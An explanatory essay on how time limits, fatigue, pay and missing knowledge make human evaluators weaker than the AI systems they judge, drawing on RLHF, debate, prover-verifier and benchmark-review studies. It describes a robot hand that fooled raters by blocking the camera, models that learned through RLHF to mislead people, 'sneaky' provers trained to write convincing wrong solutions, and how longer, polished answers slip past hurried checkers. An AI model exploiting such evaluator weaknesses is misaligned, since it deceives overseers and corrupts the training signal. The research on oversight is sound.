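# How time limits, fatigue, pay and missing knowledge make evaluators weaker than the AI systems they judge

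## How an evaluator can be weaker than a model without being less capable overall

Developers of AI systems rely on evaluators to judge what the systems produce. An evaluator is usually a paid worker, but sometimes an ordinary user or another AI model. Evaluators compare two answers from a chatbot, check a program for bugs, or watch a second or two of a simulated robot. Developers often use these judgements in training, so approving a bad output can teach the system to produce more like it.

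OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early example, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects and learned from people's verdicts on video clips of its behaviour. The robot instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved.

By any general standard, these people were far more capable than the robot, which had not learned to pick up the object in front of it and had no concept from its training of deceiving anyone. They got one judgement wrong because they were looking at a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene and could not gauge depth. The researchers fixed the problem without finding cleverer evaluators, by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

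### How ratings become a training signal

The robot learned through an early form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (the software that acts) tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward that a programmer defined in advance. That works for a video game with a score, but less well for "do a backflip", which is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the programmer's formula with human comparisons.

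Their procedure has three parts, which run at the same time. The agent acts, and a contractor watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one (or calls a tie, or answers "can't tell"). Contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair. A separate neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict those choices. It gives every moment of behaviour a number, adds up the numbers over each clip, and turns the two totals $R_1$ and $R_2$ into a probability that the evaluator will prefer clip 1:

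$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

When two options have equal totals, the predicted probability that a person will choose either one is 50%. An option that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's numbers until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the agent changes its behaviour to increase the reward that the model predicts.

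The reward model exists because people are slow and expensive. For the backflip, a human evaluator made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model judged the rest in their place.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for evaluators' mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random. Random mistakes tend to average out over enough comparisons. But the people watching the robot hand consistently favoured a particular wrong behaviour, and averaging doesn't remove that kind of mistake. A reward model trained on their verdicts learns it too.

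Chatbot developers apply the same steps to pairs of written replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now only one part of that training, alongside methods such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. The evaluator's weaknesses matter less when a program checks the answers. RLHF is used for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and Lambert writes that the reward signal there is "at best a proxy".

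A proxy for what, though? Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to run together:

- True quality, $R^*$, is whether the output really is good. Researchers typically establish it with expert evaluators who have no time limit, which costs too much for training at scale.
- Human approval, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what individual evaluators decide in practice, usually against the clock.
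- Predicted approval, $R^{\text{train}}$, is a cheap automatic estimate of human approval, such as a reward model's score.

The system trains only on predicted approval, which can differ from true quality for two reasons. The first is that the reward model may mispredict what people would approve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its labels. Optimising against a small model first raised the large model's score and then lowered it. Failures of this kind are often visible. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that exploited an automatic score and wrote barely readable summaries, which any reader could reject. The second reason is that people may approve of bad output. This is more worrying, because the person who would have rejected the output is the one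 who misjudged it. If people fall for confident rhetoric, a reward model trained on their judgements will score rhetoric highly, and the system that trains against it may end up persuading people of wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues went on to find.

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) writes the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, $M = G + \xi$, and shows that pushing $M$ ever higher can either maximize or minimize $G$, depending on how extreme the discrepancy gets and how it relates to the goal. When the measure is human approval, the discrepancy is the evaluators' error. An error rate that looks tolerable on ordinary outputs may therefore be a poor guide to outputs that training has selected for approval.

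### Ahead on average, behind on the task at hand

An *overall capability gap* is a difference in ability between a model and an evaluator, averaged over a broad range of tasks. A *local weakness* is an evaluator's inferiority to a model on one kind of task, or in one *evaluation condition*, whatever the averages look like. The evaluation condition covers the circumstances of a judgement: the time allowed, the workload, the pay, any feedback on past verdicts, and the information and tools at hand. ("Inferiority" sounds odd for the robot hand, which judged nothing. What it could put on the screen went beyond what people could check on the screen, and that is enough.)

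An evaluator can be more accurate than a model overall and still be weaker on some questions. On *ARFBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time-series data for engineers who respond to software incidents, human experts beat the best model by 8.8 percentage points in accuracy, though newer models may have erased that lead. The experts and the models got different questions wrong. At least one expert correctly answered 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also got some questions right that experts missed, so a hypothetical team of GPT-5 and one expert would have reached 87.2% accuracy under ideal conditions, well above either alone. The models tended to lack domain knowledge, while the experts tended to misread fine detail or instructions. *ARFBench* tentatively attributes the experts' errors to a tedious task and an interface that did not let them interact with the data.

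*ARFBench* tested *solving ability*, which is how often someone produces the right answer unaided. Evaluators need *judging ability*, which is how well they can tell someone else's right answers from wrong ones. RLHF is based on the assumption that judging is usually easier than solving. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argue that people can often evaluate whether a system has achieved an outcome more easily than they can specify the outcome. The backflip supports this, since the OpenAI team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

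The robot hand is a fairly pure counterexample. Its evaluators could presumably have picked up a ball themselves, but they couldn't tell from that camera whether the robot had. Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem with Atari games. They told contractors to play each game for five minutes before rating anything, so that they knew roughly what good play involved. On most games, agents trained on the contractors' feedback did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. But on Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

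To measure how well an evaluator judges, a study needs *gold labels*, the verdicts it treats as correct, which come from tests, known answers or unhurried experts. The share of an evaluator's verdicts that match these labels can mislead. If 90 of 100 outputs are right, an evaluator who approves everything scores 90% without catching a single error. The *false acceptance rate* (many papers call it the false positive rate) is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right, which is 100% in this example. It is the number to look at first when the concern is what a system can get past people.

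### The same person, or a different one?

Local weaknesses can be sorted by what fixes them. A weakness is *situational* if the same evaluator judges correctly once given more time, rest, a better reward or the missing information. It is a *domain weakness* if judging correctly takes a different person, with knowledge or skill that the evaluator lacks. The robot hand counts as situational, because the remedy was a few white lines in the picture.

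*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports a very small pretest that illustrates a domain weakness. A programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification, without knowing that the researchers had planted some. Only the programmer noticed the opening for an SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through an input field. Another hour with the document would probably not have helped the psychologists. On a planted ethical problem, however, one of the psychologists described the whole surveillance scheme, including a buried opt-out, while the programmer flagged only a concern about user experience. Three people are too few to support a general conclusion, but the case illustrates how the better evaluator can change from one part of a document to the next. Companies have made some allowance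 for gaps in expertise. According to Android Authority, contractors who rated Google's Gemini at one time had instructions to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, for instance in coding or mathematics.

Many cases are mixed. Someone who cannot code could learn to in six months, so the test needs a limit on how much extra time counts as lifting the condition. A few hours seems fair, but a course of study does not. Knowledge also makes evaluators faster. An expert may see in one minute an error that a layperson would find only after an afternoon's reading, so a three-minute limit hardly affects the expert but severely limits the layperson. Haste can also leave evaluators with missing information, as when they have a full document on screen but read only a tenth of it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues,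 2023) describes this as effective partial observability.

The output also matters. The overloaded evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) often skimmed or matched keywords instead of checking the reasoning, and had trouble detecting logical contradictions in plausible answers. The study attributes the resulting errors to the answer and the reader together. That seems right, and it means that any measure of an evaluator's weakness depends on which outputs the evaluator judged.

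### Better than whom?

Ajeya Cotra's 2021 term "narrowly superhuman" was an influential way of expressing this idea. It describes a model that is better at a task than a particular group of people, such as the online gig workers who give feedback on it, though experts may be better still. Cotra's running example was GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, which was trained on so much text about illness that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on the internet. The Go program AlphaGo Zero was a less useful example, even though it beat every human player, because the rules of Go determine who wins and training therefore requires no human judgment.

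Cotra also proposed an experiment called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. They then look for a procedure that lets the less capable group reach the same judgements as the more capable group without that group's help. The experiment suits domain weakness, where the two groups are different people. It can also be adapted to situational weakness by using the same person in both roles, rushed in the less capable one and unhurried in the more capable one.

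Whether a model is only "narrowly" ahead of people depends on which people it is compared with, so any claim about a gap should name them. A model that knows more medicine than the average person probably knows more chemistry and politics too, so its lead over the average person is broad. Its lead over a specialist is narrow or nonexistent.

Casper and colleagues describe four ways evaluators fail. Evaluators make simple mistakes because their time, attention or care is limited, and piece-rate pay gives them a reason to cut corners. They may see only part of the situation, as with the robot hand. They may be unable to judge a hard task even with full information and ample time. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, which Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Finally, a system can mislead them.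 Casper and colleagues call carelessness and partial views "tractable", meaning that better methods within RLHF could address them. They call inability on hard tasks and openness to being misled "fundamental", meaning that a full solution would require a method other than RLHF.

The division between tractable and fundamental problems is similar but not identical to the one between situational and domain weakness. A lay evaluator's ignorance of tax law is a domain weakness, but a company can fix it within RLHF by hiring a tax lawyer. The problem becomes fundamental when there is no better person to hire. Casper and colleagues concede that the boundary is not strict, since they count careless mistakes as tractable even though nobody can eliminate them entirely.

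Their basic formula for feedback makes a verdict depend on the evaluator, the example and random noise. They acknowledge that the formula is a simplification. It has no separate term for the evaluation condition, and adding one raises the empirical question of how many more wrong outputs an evaluator accepts when they have three minutes instead of an hour, have already judged two hundred others, earn the same for a careless verdict as for a careful one, or have never studied the subject. If the answers vary a lot, a single gap between a model and a person may describe very little, and it may be more useful to measure a separate gap for each task and condition.

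## Time limits: what evaluators miss when they cannot finish checking

To check an answer, an evaluator usually reads the question, works out what a right answer would have to look like, follows the reasoning line by line and redoes whatever seems doubtful. An evaluator who runs out of time partway must still give a verdict. They can judge the unchecked part only by cues, such as whether the text is fluent, sounds confident and is formatted like right answers they have seen before.

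Going by cues is reasonable when a person wrote the answer, because careless work often looks careless, and a neat answer is probably right more often than a messy one. But a language model can easily produce a neat answer whether or not it is right.

A toy model shows what the deadline does. Suppose every wrong answer contains one error, equally likely to be anywhere in it, and the evaluator never misses an error in the part they check. They get through a fraction $f$ of the answer before time runs out. When they have found nothing wrong so far, they accept the answer with probability $a$. Their false acceptance rate is then

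$$(1 - f) \times a$$

An evaluator who checks 60% of each answer, and accepts nine in ten of the answers where that part shows no error, accepts 36% of wrong answers. With time to finish, the same person would accept none. A system can get more wrong answers accepted without getting better at the task, because longer answers lower the share that is checked ($f$) and more polished ones raise the chance that the evaluator accepts an answer without finishing the check ($a$).

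*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a model's wrong solution to a grade-school problem about paint. Two flatmates want to cover 1,150 square feet and split the bill, and a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. Dividing 1,150 by 400 gives 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. The model wrote 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and arrived at $100 each. Its other steps are fine. By a rough count, the problem and solution together run to 330 words, and the wrong division comes after about 200. The study's main experiment had a 45-second limit. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about 190 words in that time and stop just before the error.

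### Reading against the clock

Time limits are much harder to meet when the documents are long. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,750 words. At an assumed ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, an average passage takes about 15 minutes to read.

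| Time with the passage | Words read | Share of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | about 170 | 4% |
| 90 seconds | 375 | 10% |
| 3 minutes | 750 | 20% |
| 5 minutes | 1,250 | 33% |
| 15 minutes | 3,750 | 100% |

Wen and colleagues later gave evaluators at most three minutes to judge an answer about such a passage, and ten to judge a program. In three minutes, a typical reader would get through a fifth of the text, and a fast reader, at 400 words a minute, only about a third.

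People in a hurry search for a word from the question and read around it instead of reading from the beginning. This works if one sentence contains the answer, but it works badly if the answer depends on several distant parts of a story, or on something that never happens in it.

Pang and colleagues designed their dataset around this difference. They hired 22 writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read passages in full and write ten four-option questions on each. Crowdworkers from a single pool of 45 then answered the questions under two conditions. In the hurried condition, they read the question and options at leisure, then saw the passage for 40 seconds and had five more seconds to choose. In the unhurried condition, they read the whole passage and answered all 20 questions about it with no time limit.

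Hurried annotators chose the right option 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Unhurried annotators matched the gold label 91.2% of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because the gold labels came largely from the same annotators' majority votes. Pang and colleagues therefore had three new unhurried annotators answer each question in a sample of 367, and their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time.

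A time limit would not produce a gap of over 40 percentage points on just any question, because writers earned a bonus for each question that most hurried annotators got wrong and unhurried annotators agreed on. Hurried annotators also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned to search more cleverly. Unhurried annotators also earned a larger bonus per right answer. Still, this is about as clear a situational weakness as anyone has measured, since both groups came from the same pool, everyone could read, and the answers were in the text.

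Unhurried annotators took 50 to 60 minutes to answer 20 questions, so on average they spent no longer on each question than a three-minute limit would allow. They did much better than hurried annotators because they read the passage once and used that reading for all 20 questions. A three-minute limit is therefore harshest when every judgement comes with a new document, and a company could make it much less harsh by giving each evaluator many questions about the same document.

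### Arguments from both sides

Perhaps someone who has read all the material could help evaluators who can't, by arguing for an answer. In a proposal called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person with less time or knowledge picks the winner. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this on QuALITY passages in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, with human writers standing in for the AI systems. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, and each chose up to three quotations as evidence. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the passage, which they saw either alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

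The quotations helped. The arguments had no clear effect, and judges were most accurate with the quotations alone.

Debate did not measurably help judges even when each side could point out the other's mistakes. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments, raised the time limit to five minutes and kept only the better half of a pilot group as judges. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% without arguments, and right 72.2% and wrong 20.7% with arguments and counter-arguments. They abstained on the rest. These differences are not statistically significant, so they don't establish that debate did harm.

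In pilot rounds for the first study, Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds and found virtually no difference in accuracy. At 250 words a minute, a judge could read about 7% of a passage in 60 seconds and 13% in 120, and neither is likely to be enough to settle a hard question. Most judges in the main experiment didn't use their full 90 seconds. Clicking on a quotation scrolled the passage to a relevant place, which judges might not have found with another 30 seconds of skimming.

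*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, later found that debates between language models did help human judges. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. This fits the earlier finding about quotations and suggests that debate helps judges who are short of time or information when it produces evidence they can check quickly.

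### Right answers that people cannot check in time

In the reading experiments, people wrote the questions and the arguments. Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied what happens to evaluators as a model is trained further. They chose grade-school mathematics, which their contractors already knew, so a lack of subject knowledge probably doesn't explain their results.

They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and began to work each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right.

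Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the model before this training and at two later points. The researchers told contractors that they might not manage to read everything, that "this is by design", and that they should guess from what they had read if time ran out. They paid contractors for completing the work and gave them no feedback on their verdicts. The main experiment collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, none of whom worked for more than four hours, so that practice and fatigue would not distort the results. The researchers excluded four contractors whose verdicts were statistically no better than chance.

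The contractors reliably told right solutions from wrong ones when the solutions came from the model before training. As the model's training went on, they became noticeably less accurate and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, which are the ones where a check is most useful.

Training rewarded the model only for its final answer, not for fooling people, and nothing in training kept the working readable. In terms of the toy model, $f$ fell as a side effect. Evaluation becomes unreliable for a different reason in RLHF, where human approval is itself the target.

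The experiment had no group with unlimited time, so it cannot separate the effect of the time limit from that of prose nobody could follow in an hour. The researchers also marked solutions right or wrong by their final answers, while the contractors had to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected a garbled solution with a correct final answer would presumably count as mistaken. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be false rejection, and the false acceptance rate may have risen by less than the fall in accuracy suggests.

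### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between language models to restore *legibility*, their word for how easily someone can check an answer. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. The prover must convince the verifier with correct solutions when instructed to be helpful, and with wrong ones when instructed to be sneaky.

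Each round has two phases. First, the researchers train a fresh verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds. Then they train the prover against that verifier. For every problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score to get $V'$. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

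A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. Under the last line, a solution that convinces the verifier less than average loses a point even if it is correct, so the helpful prover has to be clear as well as correct. The sneaky prover keeps producing errors that get past the current verifier, and these go into the next verifier's training data.

Over the rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution. The helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors given 45 seconds judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it was considerably better at mathematics than the original model, and its solutions were just as legible. The researchers were surprised that solutions made clearer to a small model were also clearer to people. One possible reason is that neither a small model nor a hurried person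 can fill in many missing steps, so both benefit when a solution spells everything out.

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover was weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were hard to read. The method also needs problems with known answers, since the reward depends on whether each solution is right.

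Training for legibility also lowered accuracy, and the helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy instead of 80%.

There is much weaker evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch. Kirchner and colleagues state this finding in their abstract, but it rests on a pilot study that they warn is potentially flawed. Ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, with one minute per solution, so any effects of practice or fatigue can't be separated from the effects of changes in the solutions. The paint problem gives some reason to believe the finding, since early sneaky solutions were full of obvious nonsense and later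 ones often had a single local slip. GPT-4's piece-by-piece grades also showed that the solutions' average quality rose while the worst piece stayed bad. But the size of the effect on people remains unknown.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a model could write readable solutions without giving up accuracy, and suggested having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kim and Lee did this by training a *solver* only for correct answers, then training a *translator* to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated versions 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A prover that they trained in the ordinary game, where one model does both jobs, got 22.3%.

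A translator of this kind could be dangerous if it made wrong answers as persuasive as right ones. Kim and Lee's reward partly guards against this, because a translation of a wrong answer loses reward if it convinces the verifier more than average. But their models were small and old, and they ran no human tests, reporting only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. It is still unknown whether people with 45 seconds would judge the translations any better.

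### Humanity's Last Exam

Time limits cause similar problems when people write test questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in over a hundred subjects, to measure the strongest models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly a thousand experts contributed questions, each with an answer and a rationale. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question was accepted could become a co-author.

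A question went forward to review only if leading AI models failed to answer it correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded them, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a rationale fully if that would take more than five minutes. According to the instructions, a review took three to five minutes on average.

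The first filter made the reviewers' job harder. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks difficult and survives. Suppose, for illustration, that the 70,000 attempts were separate questions, that 4% had wrong official answers, and that the models failed all of those. The 13,000 surviving questions would then include 2,800 faulty ones, so the error rate would rise from 4% among submissions to more than 20% among the questions that reach reviewers.

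FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature. It estimated that 29 ± 3.7% had answers that conflicted with the literature, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's makers then reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. They found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count. They estimated 15.4% for the whole public set.

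Reviewers can disagree with an official answer that is correct. Phan and colleagues report several cases in which one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the official answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Their lower figure depends on having several reviewers per question and giving its author a chance to reply, which takes far more than five minutes.

The makers also paid outsiders to report errors, had students solve a sample of questions in full, and announced a version that they would keep updating. The largest revision came from a team at Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside experts, AI models and internal reviewers. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the repairs corrected the wording or the rationale rather than the answer.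 The eight models they tested scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was faulty. Anyone who used the original scores to estimate how far models trailed experts would have overestimated the gap.

The question writers were in a similar position to an AI system in training. They worked for a reward, and a faulty question could earn it by passing an automatic filter and a reviewer who had only a few minutes. Most of the writers presumably believed their answers were right. So errors can accumulate where checking stops even when nobody intends to deceive and the reviewers are as able and well educated as the people they review. The time limit was probably not the only cause, because the instructions also excused reviewers who lacked the background to check an answer. Some of the errors therefore reflect reviewers'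 limited knowledge of the subject.

### What more time can repair

More time helps most when evaluators have the necessary skill and the relevant material in front of them, as in QuALITY. Even then, they need enough extra time to complete an important step, which in QuALITY meant reading the full text rather than skimming for another minute.

The cost of giving evaluators more time depends on how many questions share one reading. Based on the average payments that Pang and colleagues report, a hurried answer cost about 33 cents and an unhurried one about 73 cents. The unhurried price was that low because twenty questions shared one reading. If every question had come with a new passage, 15 minutes of reading at the same hourly rate would have added about $4 per question. That is roughly twelve times the price of a hurried answer, which helps explain why developers set time limits.

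Some errors remain however long people look, as Saunders and colleagues found with evaluators who were not rushed. In QuALITY, three unhurried readers voting together still got 10.9% of the harder questions wrong. Extra time also doesn't help evaluators who submit early, as most of Parrish and colleagues' judges did. Zhai and colleagues could not settle 689 questions, so they labelled each with the kind of specialist who might be able to.

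## Fatigue and workload: how judgement declines over a session

Tired evaluators use their time badly even when they have enough of it. By the two-hundredth answer, they approve a doubtful step instead of rereading it. Even the four-hour cap in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment may have been too long to prevent fatigue, because people get worse at some tasks within half an hour.

### Watching for a long time

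In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of this decline. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a clock-like dial and reported when it occasionally moved two steps at once. They missed noticeably more of these double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. Klein and Feltmate review 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement* (2025).

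A falling detection rate can have several causes. Suppose a batch of 1,000 answers contains 100 wrong ones. Early in a session, an evaluator catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 right answers. Later, on a similar batch, the same evaluator catches only 60, so their false acceptance rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. The number of right answers they flag in the later batch helps to show why.

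| | Wrong answers caught (of 100) | Right answers flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 80 | 90 |
| Later, less willing to flag | 60 | 28 |
| Later, less able to tell | 60 | 90 |
| Later, approving a quarter of the answers unread | 60 | 68 |

The "less willing" and "less able" rows use the standard model of such decisions, in which evaluators' impressions of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. The less willing evaluator can still tell the answers apart as well as before. If they returned to their old threshold, they would again catch 80 wrong answers and flag 90 right ones. The less able evaluator would have to flag about 220 right answers to catch 80 wrong ones. Psychologists call the ability to tell the answers apart *sensitivity* and the threshold for flagging them the *criterion*. On the usual calculation, an evaluator who skips a quarter of the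 answers would appear both less able and less willing, even though they judge the answers they do read as they did before.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about why people report fewer signals as a session goes on. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that people became less able to detect one. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that the ability to detect signals fell, with an average effect size of 0.71, between medium and large by the usual convention.

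Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this fall is an artefact. People raise almost no false alarms in an easy task, so the false alarm rate can hardly drop further. If they grow more reluctant to respond, only their missed targets increase, and the formula counts this as lost sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and, for one group, mixed in words for animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures alone, people had become more reluctant to respond but no less able to tell the two apart. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur, but they think this doesn't justify ruling out a real fall in sensitivity in every case.

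The laboratory results may not apply well to reading AI output. Most of these experiments used brief flashes, tones or movements. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view, and a wrong answer stays on an evaluator's screen until they give a verdict. So an effect size of 0.71 for faint flashes is a poor guide to how many bad proofs a tired reader will accept.

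### When errors become rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers show this *low-prevalence effect* too.

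The evidence on whether people become less willing to report a target or less able to detect it is much clearer for rare targets than for vigilance. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (an effect size of 1.80), but their sensitivity did not reliably change (0.13). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so 1.80 may be too high, but there is little doubt that people demanded more evidence.

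In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to moments when the searcher's mind was elsewhere. If they are right, some of what looks like a stricter threshold may be closer to the last row of the table.

Evaluators can therefore miss a larger share of an AI model's errors as the model improves. Suppose Wolfe's miss rates applied to answers. Evaluators would let through 35 errors in 1,000 answers from a model that is wrong half the time, and three in 1,000 from a model that is wrong 1% of the time. Users would still be far better off with the second model, but each of its errors would be about four times as likely to get past the evaluator. A false acceptance rate that a company measured on last year's model, or on a test set in which half the answers were wrong, would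 then be too low for a newer, more accurate model.

### Approving the same request again

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask permission before they act, and users may answer dozens of requests in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

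The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's own figures on its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That number alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, because careful users would approve about as many if 97% of the requests were safe.

To measure mistakes, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

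This decline is large, but testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few requests, so fatigue within the session can explain at most the further 12 points. Perhaps they brought the habit of approving requests from their own work. They were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and may have assumed that nothing bad could happen.

The 13.6% figure is poor even allowing for the experiment's limitations. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the results can't separate their willingness to refuse from their ability to recognise danger. It also doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. People who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic published the results to justify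 replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes for whole tasks, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of these plan rejections presumably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a concern about danger. Still, users who click through commands evidently read at least some of the plans.

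Many permission requests are also hard to judge even when the user isn't tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave users too little information. For example, a request might show a routine-looking command to run a setup script but not the harmful code inside the script, so a rested user would approve it too.

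### People who review AI output

Users say much the same about themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most of the code reviewers surveyed reported that AI had increased the number of changes they had to review. These accounts describe how the work feels, but how tired people feel may not match how well they catch errors.

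In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 annotators ten tables of company emissions, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI system, and asked whether the figure was right. Half of the annotators also had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more figures, both wrong and right. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for who the annotators were and how long they took. This matches the "less willing" row of the table, because a little extra effort per rejection made people more accepting without making them worse at telling right from wrong. Ten tables are too few to show a decline over a session, so the result concerns workload rather than tiredness.

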